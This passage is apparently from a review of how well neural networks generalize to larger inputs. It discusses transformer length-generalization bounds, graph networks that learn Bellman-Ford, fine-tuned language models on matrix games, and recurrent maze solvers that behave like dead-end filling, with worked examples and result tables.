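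In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) come closer to an ordinary test, where a model is right on most strings but not all. They prove that if two transformers that round everywhere agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on all strings. They then consider random strings of length up to K, where K is sufficiently larger than C. If a trained transformer differs from the true rule on at most a fraction ε of these strings, it differs on less than 3ε of random strings at any greater maximum length. The proof treats the pair of transformers as an automaton that can stay in a state but never return to one it has left. On a long random string, such an automaton almost always reaches a state it cannot leave, so further symbols make no difference.

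The same theory predicts that a few long training strings can be more useful than many short ones. Suppose there are two symbols and C is 30. Compared with very long training strings, the bound requires about a billion times as many strings when their length is at most 30, but less than twice as many when it is at most 60. However, the guarantee covers only averages over random strings. Random strings would almost never include a real puzzle written out as text, so a model could satisfy the guarantee and still fail on every large puzzle.

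Experiments broadly agree with this theory. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings up to length 200 stayed accurate up to length 500 on languages that C-RASP can express, but became less accurate on the others as strings got longer. Yang and colleagues note that trained transformers always get worse once strings are long enough, even on languages that C-RASP can express.

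### Shortest paths on graphs of any size

Stronger guarantees exist for graph neural networks that find shortest paths. A graph is a set of nodes, some joined by edges, and here each edge has a length. The network must find the distance from a marked source node to every other node.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node in rounds. At the start, the source has distance 0 and every other node has a very large number, β, which means "not reached yet". Each round compares a node's current distance with each neighbour's current distance plus the length of the connecting edge, and the smallest becomes the node's new distance. Suppose edges join the source S to A (length 4), S to B (length 1), B to A (length 2) and A to C (length 1).

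| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | β | β | β |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | β |
| After round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, A's distance is updated to the shorter route through B. C's distance is still based on A's old distance of 4 and is corrected in round 3. After K rounds, each node's distance is the length of the shortest path with at most K edges. Every node uses the same local rule, which does not include the size of the graph.

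A message-passing graph network has the same structure. In each layer, every node combines the numbers held by its neighbours with the lengths of the edges between them, and all nodes use the same parameters. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks in which each node takes the minimum over its neighbours, as Bellman-Ford does. Their simplest example has one layer and five parameters. Apart from a step that replaces negative numbers by zero, each node computes the minimum of

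α × (neighbour's distance) + β′ × (edge length) + γ,

where the five parameters together determine α, β′ and γ. The network carries out one round of Bellman-Ford exactly when α and β′ are 1 and γ is 0. Each training answer is an equation for these three numbers, so a few well-chosen graphs can fix them, much as two points fix a straight line. Nerem and colleagues use eight graphs, each a path with one or two edges. If the network's error on every node of these graphs is below ε/20, then on any graph whatever, its answer for a true one-round distance x lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε.

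Larger networks have many more parameters, and small graphs alone would not determine them all. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a penalty on complexity, to the training loss. The penalty is a constant η times the number of nonzero parameters.

1. A network with L layers, whose internal networks each have m layers, can carry out K rounds of Bellman-Ford with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters. With two of each, that makes ten.
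2. A network with fewer non-zero parameters must make large errors on at least one of the training graphs. The lowest possible total loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K), and a network that implements Bellman-Ford reaches it.
3. A network close to this minimum has no parameters to spare, so its calculation simplifies to K rounds of adding, taking minimums and multiplying by constants.
4. If these constants were far from the values in Bellman-Ford, the network would make errors on the training graphs. They must therefore be close, and the remaining errors add up to a small proportion of the true distance.

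If the loss is within a small enough ε of its minimum, the error on any graph is at most Mε times the true K-round distance, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, because the count does not change smoothly. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) replaced the count with a weighted sum of the parameters' absolute values. For a network with K layers, they also reduced the training set to K + 1 path graphs. If the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible, and ε is below 1/2, the network approximates every K-round distance x to within ε(x + 1). For three rounds, four training graphs are enough, and with ε = 0.01 the error on a distance of 50 is at most 0.51 in a graph of any size.

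"Any size" refers to the number of nodes. A network trained for three rounds finds the best path with at most three edges, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will find paths with more edges. The penalty and the edge lengths in the training graphs must also grow exponentially with K. The theorem also does not show that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss, although in Wittig and colleagues' experiments with two and three rounds, the error did not rise between test graphs of 64 and 1,024 nodes.

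Wittig and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, which relies on the Lipschitz property that bounded exploitability when payoffs changed. Suppose that every possible input lies within a distance r of some training example. Suppose also that the model's output changes by at most B times the change in its input, and the correct answer by at most B* times. The error on a new input is then at most

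Br + (error on the nearest training example) + B*r.

If B and B* are both 2, r is 0.01 and the training error is 0.01, the total is at most 0.05. The bound on exploitability applied to a fixed pair of strategies, but this one also covers a model that changes its answer. However, training has to keep B small, which again requires a regulariser.

The theorem applies only if some finite set of examples comes close to every graph, however large. Under a suitable measure of the distance between graphs, such a set exists for K rounds of Bellman-Ford, but not for the apparently simpler task of counting a node's neighbours. There are infinitely many possible counts, each at least 1 away from every other, so no finite set can be close to all of them. A network that adds 1 for each neighbour would count correctly at every size, but this theorem cannot guarantee that training will produce one.

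### Assumptions that fail for large language models

In the shortest-path theorems, the researchers know the true rule, choose a network that can express it and can calculate the lowest possible loss. If a trained network's loss is close to that minimum, the theorems certify the network on every graph without further testing. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Its training data are mostly text that people wrote for other purposes, including wrong answers, and a low loss on text in general does not show that the model is close to the best rule for matrix games or mazes.

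A language model's architecture limits what it can compute, but the limit is too loose to help. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use the smaller result. The first has a factor equal to the number of values a stored number can take, raised to the dimension of an attention head plus one. With 16-bit numbers and 64-dimensional heads, this factor alone exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The second formula grows steeply with the number of different symbols, and language models use tens of thousands. Their theorems also leave out features of real language models, such as the signals that encode each symbol's position in the text.

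There is also no proof that ordinary training finds the simplest rule that fits the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal learner is computationally intractable, since no efficient general method is known even for finding the smallest automaton consistent with given data. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantees for C-RASP likewise assume a learner that fits the training data perfectly and favours simple models. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner that draws parameters at random until the model fits all the data. This method favours rules that many parameter settings can produce. Gradient descent may favour similar rules, but it is a different method. In practice, training runs that fit the same data equally well can produce different rules, a problem known as underspecification.

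Tests on larger problems can still distinguish between particular rules. For example, a game with three actions per player can distinguish a general procedure from the short saddle-point method for two-action games. But none of these theorems gives a practical number of actions that would distinguish a general procedure from every other rule a language model might have learned.

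## Language models trained on small matrix games

Theory does not determine how large the test games must be, so experimenters have to try different sizes. Nie and colleagues trained their language model on games with two or three actions per player, then tested it on games with up to twenty actions and on payoffs drawn from other distributions.

### The games and the two training methods

The generator fills a square matrix with whole numbers from −9 to 9, each equally likely, and then rescales them so that the largest and smallest payoffs differ by 2. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 such matrices with two actions per player and about 320 billion with three. Each of the 2,000 training steps uses newly generated games, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing answers to whole three-action matrices. The prompt contains only the numbers, without a story or a name for the game. The model must reply in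 JSON with two lists of probabilities, one for each player.

The model is Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters and which Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, released in February 2026. Nie and colleagues left its original parameters alone and trained a small set of additional ones, 0.65 per cent of the total, using a technique called LoRA. They compared two ways of training them:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a linear-programming solver computes an equilibrium for each game, and the model learns to reproduce the solver's answer.
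- In the second method, which they call VERGE, the model never sees an equilibrium. It writes eight answers to each game, each answer earns a reward of 1 minus its exploitability on their scale, and training makes the better answers more likely.

Below, "the answer-trained model" is the one produced by the first method, and "the reward-trained model" is the one produced by the second. The reward penalizes wrong answers only mildly. In matching pennies with one payoff raised to 2, the exact equilibrium gets a reward of 1, and the 50/50 answer, which was correct before the change, still gets 0.917.

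Each answer contains a strategy for both players, and the reward depends on how close the pair is to equilibrium. Nie and colleagues proved that a model learns nothing from one simple form of competing against itself. In this form, the trainer scores the same answer once as the row player's, for a reward of r, and once as the column player's, for −r, and compares all these rewards in one group. Their average is exactly zero, so one score pushes the model towards the answer as strongly as the other pushes it away.

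### From three actions to seven

The untrained model answered textbook games perfectly when they appeared under their usual names. On random games without names, it solved 34 per cent with two actions per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered its score on two-action games from 34 to 10 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the textbook answers.

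That is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the names. The answer to a textbook game is usually a single action or an even mix, while a random matrix may require playing an action with probability 7/19. Presenting matching pennies without its name would be a cleaner test. The answer format also matters, because Nie and colleagues accepted only the JSON, so the low scores are for answers given without written working. By default, Qwen3.5-9B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in that mode it scores 83 per cent on problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, according to Qwen.

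The table gives the percentage of games solved at each size. Each entry is based on 50 games, and the figures for trained models are averages over three training seeds. A game counts as solved if the answer's exploitability is below 0.10. "Best of four" means the model answered each game four times and the testers kept the least exploitable answer.

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
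| Untrained, best of four | 34 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer-trained, best of four | 100 | 97 | 78 | 61 | 50 | 32 |
| Answer-trained, first answer | 100 | 84 | 49 | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| Reward-trained, best of four | 85 | 66 | 50 | 37 | 29 | 18 |
| Reward-trained, first answer | 77 | 50 | 31 | 21 | 11 | 7 |
| Cautious pure strategies | 72 | 74 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 10 |
| Uniform play | 18 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

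Training transferred to larger games. At 5×5, a size not used in its training, the answer-trained model's first answer passed a third of the time, while the untrained model's never passed. A second model, Llama-3-8B, scored almost the same at 5×5 after the same supervised training, with 61 per cent for the best of four answers and 36 per cent for the first.

It is harder to tell how much of a procedure the models learned. The table's row for cautious pure strategies gives the scores for a simple rule: the row player picks the row whose worst payoff is highest, and the column player picks the column whose largest payment is lowest. Nie and colleagues point out that both trained models beat this rule at 5×5, but they compare the best of a model's four answers with the rule's single answer. On first answers, the answer-trained model scores 33 to the rule's 28 at 5×5, 23 to 28 at 6×6 and 12 to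 10 at 7×7. With 50 games, the standard error of a score can be as large as seven percentage points, so these differences are too small to show which does better. The reward-trained model's first answers do worse than the rule at every size above 2×2.

The cautious rule does well on small games because it is exactly right whenever there is a saddle point. In a 2×2 game with four different payoffs, an entry is a saddle point in one of the six orderings of itself and its neighbours in the row and column. There are four entries, so two-thirds of random 2×2 games have a saddle point. The same calculation gives 4 per cent for 5×5 games. Most of the rule's 28 per cent at that size must therefore come from the lenient pass mark.

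Allowing four attempts also helps the trained models less than it would if every answer were equally likely to pass. At 5×5, the best-of-four score is 61 per cent, but it would be 80 per cent if each of the four attempts had an independent 33 per cent chance of passing. The model tends to solve some games repeatedly and miss others on every attempt.

### Payoffs from a different distribution

For the payoff test, Nie and colleagues replaced the whole-number payoffs with payoffs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They expected the reward-trained model to cope better, because exploitability changes smoothly with the payoffs while a solver's answer can change abruptly. The first result matched this expectation, with the reward-trained model solving 83 per cent of 30 Gaussian games with eight actions per player and the answer-trained model solving 50 per cent.

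That result came from one training seed. When they repeated the test with three seeds and 100 games, the order reversed:

| Gaussian games | Answer-trained | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 49 (±2) | 36 (±29) |
| 10×10 | 44 (±8) | 28 (±30) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across seeds. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 29 points, the reward-trained model's average has a standard error of about 17 points, so the replication does not show that the answer-trained model is better at 8×8 either. It removes the evidence that rewards produce better transfer on average, and Nie and colleagues withdrew that interpretation. Versions of the reward-trained model saved after 600 steps averaged 45 per cent at 8×8 and 53 per cent at 10×10, but with standard deviations of 22 and 34 points.

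The test also changes the payoffs and the size of the games together, since neither model had trained on more than three actions. On 8×8 games with the familiar whole-number payoffs, the single-seed models solved only 23 per cent (reward-trained) and 10 per cent (answer-trained), far less than on 8×8 games with the unfamiliar Gaussian payoffs. Uniform play also passed more of the Gaussian games (33 per cent, against 3 per cent with whole-number payoffs), so these games were easier to pass.

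### Why uniform play improves with size

A short estimate shows why uniform play passes more often as Gaussian games get larger. The payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both players choose each of their n actions equally often.

1. Each row then earns the average of its n payoffs. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, use the fact that such an average has variance 1/n, so it typically lies within about 1/√n of zero.
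2. A player who deviates picks the best of n such averages. The largest of eight draws from a standard bell curve is 1.42 on average, so in an 8×8 game the best row earns about 1.42/√8 = 0.50. The column player can gain about as much, which makes the exploitability about 1.0.
3. The 64 payoffs run from about −2.35 to 2.35, a range of 4.7. Dividing the exploitability by twice the range gives 0.11.
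4. In a 20×20 game, the best of twenty averages is only about 1.87/√20 = 0.42, while the 400 payoffs have a range of about 5.9. The same division gives 0.07.

The pass mark of 0.10 lies between these two results. For whole numbers from −9 to 9, the range is almost always 18, or 3.3 standard deviations, and it cannot grow as the matrix does. The estimate for those games therefore stays above the pass mark, and uniform play would need about 45 actions to reach it. The estimates agree well with the percentages of games that uniform play solved:

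| Actions per player | Gaussian: estimate | Gaussian: solved | Whole numbers: estimate | Whole numbers: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | 33 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 47 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 63 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 93 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 100 | 0.13 | 10 |

Uniform play passes the test even though it is far from the equilibrium in these games. Cosson and Massoulié cite simulations from the 1980s in which optimal strategies used close to half of the available actions. In a typical 20×20 game, about half of uniform play's choices are therefore actions that an equilibrium player would never take.

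In the replication, the answer-trained model solved 44 per cent of the Gaussian 10×10 games, compared with 47 per cent for uniform play on a smaller sample. In the single-seed test on 20×20 games, the answer-trained model solved 37 per cent, which is less than uniform play would have solved without using the payoffs.

### Differences between training seeds

The three reward-trained models differed only in their training seed, but they solved 58, 40 and 14 per cent of the 5×5 games. The average, 37 per cent, is close to only one of these results.

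Other experiments have found similar differences when models face larger problems. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), hundreds of small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the training runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. An average over a few seeds can then fall between the groups, and a single seed can land in either. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some runs added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while others trained in the same way did not.

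A model's score on familiar kinds of problems may not show whether it will fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each model then learned to calculate angles from groups of four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions of this kind, the median accuracy was 89 per cent. On questions that combined the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and the models that failed on these had done as well on the single-region questions as those that succeeded.

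In that experiment, the seed of the original training usually mattered much more than the seed of the later fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues started every main run from the same pretrained Qwen model, so their seeds affect only the fine-tuning. The small spread in the answer-trained model's results shows that supervised fine-tuning of this particular model is fairly stable, but not that another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, pretrained from a different seed, would transfer equally well.

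### The failure at twelve actions

The answer-trained model solves about 1 per cent of whole-number games with twelve actions per player. Its scores look more like a steady decline as games grow than the sharp drop near twelve actions that Nie and colleagues describe. The best-of-four score is 61 per cent at five actions and 32 per cent at seven, and in single-seed tests it is between 10 and 16 per cent at eight and 7 per cent at ten.

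A long prompt alone does not cause the failure. A 12×12 matrix takes up 798 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Nie and colleagues added irrelevant notes to 3×3 games until the prompts were equally long, and success remained at 83 per cent. The model still had to write only three probabilities per player, so this control does not test whether it can write twelve.

In a second control, Nie and colleagues placed a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 matrix and filled the rest with actions that no sensible player would use. Every payoff in the new rows is lower than the lowest payoff in the original game. In the original rows, every payoff in the new columns is higher than the original maximum, so the column player, who pays these amounts, avoids them. The correct answer is the solution of the 3×3 game with zeros for all the new actions. The earlier three-action game that reduces to matching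 pennies works the same way.

The answer-trained model solved 95 per cent (±8) of these games at 12×12 and 97 per cent (±1) at 20×20. The reward-trained model, tested with one seed, solved 90 per cent at 12×12 and 76 per cent at 20×20. The untrained model solved almost none. For comparison, Nie and colleagues put the same 3×3 game in the top-left corner of a 12×12 matrix and filled the rest with random payoffs. Success fell to 6 per cent for the answer-trained model and 2 per cent for the reward-trained one.

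They argue that models that were only spotting a familiar block should also have succeeded with the random padding. This does not follow, because random padding changes the correct answer. The new actions are as good as the old ones, so the equilibrium is usually a different mix drawn from all twelve. A model that found the block, solved it and wrote zeros everywhere else would succeed with the useless actions and fail with the random ones, which is the pattern they observed. If the block sits in the top-left corner in the version with useless actions, the model would not have to look for it. With random padding, the game is essentially another random 12×12 game, and the models fail it for the same unknown reason they fail other random games of that size.

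The useless actions are also easy to recognise. A model could cross out every row that contains only very low numbers, then every column that contains only very high ones. This would solve the padded games without comparing any two actions directly. It would miss a row such as (3, 5, 2) when another row offers (6, 8, 5), because the first row is always worse by 3 but its numbers are not unusually low. A harder control would pad the matrix with copies of existing rows, each with a few points subtracted, and copies of existing columns with a few points added. The correct answer would again stay the same, but the model could not find the useless actions by looking for extreme numbers.

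Padding also makes the test easier to pass, because exploitability is divided by twice the payoff range and the new payoffs widen that range. In rock-paper-scissors with the tripled payment, uniform play narrowly fails with a score of 0.111. Adding rows of −4 and columns of 4 increases the range from 6 to 8, so uniform play over the three original actions scores 0.083 and passes. Some of the models' success on padded games may therefore come from approximate answers that would have failed on the original 3×3 game.

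The control shows that the trained models can write lists of twelve or even twenty probabilities and leave out obviously bad actions. On ordinary 12×12 games, 99 per cent of the answer-trained model's answers were readable, so its poor results there came from wrong strategies.

Output failures did affect several other models:

- A model trained on solver answers for games with three to five actions solved 62 per cent of 7×7 games, up from 32, but none of its answers at 12×12 were readable.
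- Increasing the capacity of the LoRA parameters fourfold also left no readable answers at 12×12.
- The reward-trained model produced no readable answers on 20×20 Gaussian games, so its score of zero there gives no information about its strategies.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to write out intermediate working. With training on two to five actions, 93 per cent of the answers at 12×12 were readable but only 4 per cent of the games were solved, so unreadable output does not explain most of the failures. The team did not try training all of the model's parameters or forcing the output into a valid format.

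These limits do not apply to language models in general. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on newly generated card games with betting, which they could not have seen in training. On the 27 games with exact solutions available, the leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while weaker models lost to it. However, a player can break even without finding the equilibrium. For example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally.

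### Training on one type of game and testing on others

A procedure that handles new payoffs within one type of game may not work in another. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) tested this with 49 language models of at most 3 billion parameters and fifteen classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each game and tested it on the other fourteen. The payoffs varied between examples within the rules of each game. The prompts never named the game, and random letters in random order stood for the actions, so a model could not memorise a label or a position.

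The pair of games accounted for 77.1 per cent of the variation in transfer, while the choice of model accounted for only 2.8 per cent. Most of the rest came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular pairs.

Caiata and colleagues found no meaningful transfer in either direction between the prisoner's dilemma and a game called Harmony. One action is always better in each game, so a general procedure for finding it would work equally well in both. That action is to defect in the prisoner's dilemma but to cooperate in Harmony, as in the earlier game where a lone cooperator gets 3. Training on the prisoner's dilemma did transfer to Deadlock and Compromise, where defecting is also always better.

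A narrow procedure could produce this pattern, such as choosing the action that can never leave the model with less than the other player. In all four games that action is defection, which is correct in the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise but wrong in Harmony. Changing the payoffs within the prisoner's dilemma would never reveal the mistake, because defection is correct in every version of that game.

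Transfer can also look better than it is. Caiata and colleagues score a model by the mean squared difference between its probabilities and one chosen equilibrium. When the correct answer is a single action out of two, a 50/50 answer has an error of 0.25, while a model that puts all its probability on a random action has an average error of 0.5. Such a model could halve its error by learning to answer 50/50 without using the payoffs. One of the three games that transferred best was Pure Coordination, where the target is always 50/50. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from a move towards uniform play.

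Caiata and colleagues could predict much of the transfer from two properties of a game: how evenly its equilibrium mixes the actions, and how much a player's best reply depends on what the opponent does. The predictor worked even on games they had left out when fitting it. The two properties could not explain the results for Harmony, which has the same values as the prisoner's dilemma on both.

Broader training may carry over to more games. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a language model on economics problems and found that it reached equilibrium more often in games it had not been trained on. Its performance did not change on Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles and a formula gives the winning move.

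## Solvers trained on mazes, graphs and logic puzzles

The language models trained on matrix games lost most of their accuracy on games with only a few more actions than those in training. Some networks trained on small mazes can solve mazes with a hundred times as many rooms, but fail on small mazes with an unfamiliar layout. Success on larger mazes can therefore reveal little about what a network has learned if only the size changes.

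### Networks that run longer on larger mazes

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters. A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same parameters each time, so a tester can run it for more passes on a harder problem without retraining it. The maze networks also process every small patch of the image the same way, so they can accept a maze of any size.

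Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 50,000 images of 9×9-pixel mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and five extra passes raised this to more than 70 per cent. Feed-forward networks of similar depth solved fewer. A second task was to determine, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Extra passes raised accuracy on longer strings above 90 per cent. The network solved the early bits first and the last bits at the end, much as a simple program would.

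Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted networks to learn a scalable method rather than memorise a mapping from inputs to outputs, and they described their results as algorithmic behaviour. The results are evidence against memorisation, because no 13×13 maze appeared in training. But the large mazes came from the same kind of generator as the small ones, so a procedure that works only on that generator's mazes could have produced the same scores.

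### Extra exits and loops

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility on two networks that other teams had published in 2022. DT-Net is a recurrent network, and PI-Net repeats its calculation until its internal state stops changing. Each has about 780,000 parameters and was trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels, enough for 25 rooms and the walls between them.

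With 3,000 passes, DT-Net solved all 100 larger test mazes of the same kind at every size up to 99×99 (2,500 rooms). PI-Net solved nearly all the smaller ones, but its accuracy declined above 59×59.

The training mazes also had no loops, so there was only one route between any two rooms, and the start always had a single exit. Knutson and colleagues changed these two features separately. When the start could be any room, DT-Net's accuracy at 9×9 fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some randomly chosen starts still have a single exit, so DT-Net's accuracy on starts with several exits was probably below 0.72. Accuracy fell with each additional exit, but the share of failures stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew, and extra passes did not remove them.

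The researchers opened some walls at random to create loops. Both networks' accuracy dropped rapidly as the number of openings increased, and running DT-Net for more than 30 passes made no difference. A network that solved every maze of 2,500 rooms therefore failed on mazes with loops that had only 25 rooms, the size it had trained on.

### Dead-end filling by hand

The failures on loops suggest what DT-Net had learned. Dead-end filling is a simple way to solve a maze by blocking off every room that leads nowhere. Take nine rooms in a square:

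| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

Doors connect A–B, B–C, C–F, B–E, D–E, E–H, G–H and H–I. The start is A and the finish is I.

1. D, F and G each have one door, and none of them is the start or the finish. Fill them in.
2. C had doors to B and F. With F filled, only the door to B is left, so fill C.
3. Every remaining room except the start and the finish now has two open neighbours. The rooms left are A, B, E, H and I, which form the route.

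Each decision in this method depends only on a room's immediate neighbours, never on a comparison of two routes. A network can therefore carry it out by repeating one small calculation in every room, and a longer dead-end corridor only needs more rounds. In a maze without loops, every wrong turning leads to a dead end, so the method is correct at any size.

Adding a door between E and F leaves D and G as dead ends, but B, C, F and E now form a ring in which every room has at least two open neighbours. The method stops with A, B, C, E, F, H and I all open. The shortest route does not use C or F, but further rounds would not close them.

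DT-Net made the same kind of mistake and left whole loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops, and DT-Net's output matched it on 98.8 per cent of them. The matches on mazes with loops matter most because both methods gave the same wrong answer, which is hard to explain unless the network does something close to dead-end filling. Any two correct solvers would agree on a maze without loops. PI-Net's answers looked similar but often had pieces missing, so few of them matched exactly.

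DT-Net still differs from dead-end filling on some mazes. If the start in the original maze moves from A to B, which has three exits, dead-end filling removes A, D, F and G, then C, and leaves the correct route B, E, H, I. DT-Net often fails on mazes like this, so Knutson and colleagues limit their conclusion to mazes in which the start is a dead end.

A rule that fills dead ends but never fills a room next to the start would fit the training mazes and fail here. With the start at A, the only such room is B, which is on the route anyway. With the start at B, the rule would wrongly keep A and C. Many of DT-Net's mistakes were indeed at the start or right beside it, but others removed large parts of the route, and Knutson and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The evidence favours a narrow procedure limited by the shape of the maze and hardly at all by its size.

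Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes, some with loops. Opening just 1 per cent of the walls greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. However, the new networks transferred less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify an algorithm that matched the networks' answers.

In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 parameters to solve mazes without loops, which have only one route. Training took 132 milliseconds, and the model solved every 30×30 maze in the test set. It starts with every open cell marked as part of the route and switches cells off according to their immediate neighbours. Its learned weights correspond to dead-end pruning, so the evidence that it learned this method comes from its weights as well as its outputs. Hoover and colleagues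 warn against using such easy benchmarks to judge how reasoning methods will scale.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a 10,000-parameter network whose cells exchange information only with their neighbours. Waves of activity spread through the maze and then retreat from dead ends. The network solved 100 per cent of mazes at 13×13, 59×59 and 201×201, while a network of DT-Net's design solved 99.9, 97.3 and 74.0 per cent. The 97.3 per cent does not contradict DT-Net's perfect scores in the earlier study, because a solver that fails on 3 per cent of mazes still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 100 mazes right. Part of the gap at 201×201 may come from running time, since the small network ran for 13,000 steps and the larger one for 2,000.

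### What else changes when a graph grows

A tester can enlarge a maze while keeping its local layout much the same, but this is often impossible with graphs. The best-known test of size transfer on graphs is CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms in which networks train on at most 16 items and are tested on 64. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) showed that the test inputs differ from the training inputs in much more than size.

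The benchmark's generator typically connects each pair of nodes with probability 1/2, so a node has 7.5 neighbours on average in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. Each node also has a position label, which is (i − 1)/n for node i of n, so consecutive labels are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in the test.

Changing only the node labels can make a model fail. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a model that was perfect at depth-first search on 16-node graphs. Depth-first search explores a graph by following each branch as far as it goes. They gave the model the first quarter of a 64-node graph. This smaller graph also had 16 nodes and the usual density of edges, but the model failed on it because its labels ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1.

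The researchers built graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, so that they could vary size and number of neighbours separately. One test raised the number of nodes from 16 to 32, another raised the number of neighbours from 4 to 8 at a fixed size, and a third did both. The table gives the percentage of nodes with correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage of graphs with every node correct. Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes.

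| | More nodes | More neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 81.8 (3.7) | 98.9 (81.6) | 74.6 (0.1) |
| Prim's algorithm | 95.3 (53.2) | 85.7 (4.5) | 87.0 (6.7) |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6 (87.5) | 99.4 (83.0) | 99.5 (84.9) |

Performance on depth-first search drops mainly because of the larger size, and performance on Prim's algorithm drops mainly because of the extra neighbours. A benchmark that changes both at once cannot show this difference.

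The figures in brackets are a better guide to whether a model has learned a procedure. The unrounded Bellman-Ford score is 99.57 per cent per node. If each of 32 nodes independently has that chance of being right, all 32 are right only 87 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the score for whole graphs. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reported the same gap in existing methods, which solved Bellman-Ford and Prim with high accuracy per node but poor accuracy per graph.

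High scores can also come from test graphs that are too alike. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of a graph in two. One of Mahdavi and colleagues' networks scored above 98 per cent at finding bridges in the benchmark's larger graphs, where nearly all the bridges lay on chains hanging off the main body. The researchers then built 1,000 pairs of graphs. In one graph of each pair, a single edge connected two dense clusters, making it a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between the clusters, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network judged that first edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs, or 0.7 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

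### Longer inputs and unfamiliar values

Adding items can also make the numbers in a problem harder to tell apart. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of 5 to 16 and report its class. The networks learned a score that rises with priority, but they gave some classes a small advantage, worth 0.2% to 0.6% of the priority range.

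With 16 priorities spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are about 0.06 apart, and an advantage of 0.003 rarely matters. With 4,096 priorities, they are about 0.00024 apart, and the same advantage can rank an item above a dozen with higher priorities. Even when the networks always picked the highest score, they were right on only 36 per cent of sets this large. Mohsenvand could predict each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point from these advantages alone. A tester could have found the fault without enlarging the sets, by including two items of different classes with priorities 0.001 apart.

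Longer inputs, unfamiliar values and small adversarial disturbances therefore need separate tests, as Hashemi and colleagues proposed. A transformer normally takes a weighted average over its inputs. Their tropical transformer takes a maximum instead, which suits algorithms that repeatedly find the largest or smallest number. The table compares it with an ordinary transformer on five tasks, using micro-F₁ scores as percentages, where 100 is perfect.

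| | Ordinary: longer | Ordinary: new values | Ordinary: disturbed | Tropical: longer | Tropical: new values | Tropical: disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the outer boundary of a set | 45 | 21 | 92 | 95 | 34 | 98 |
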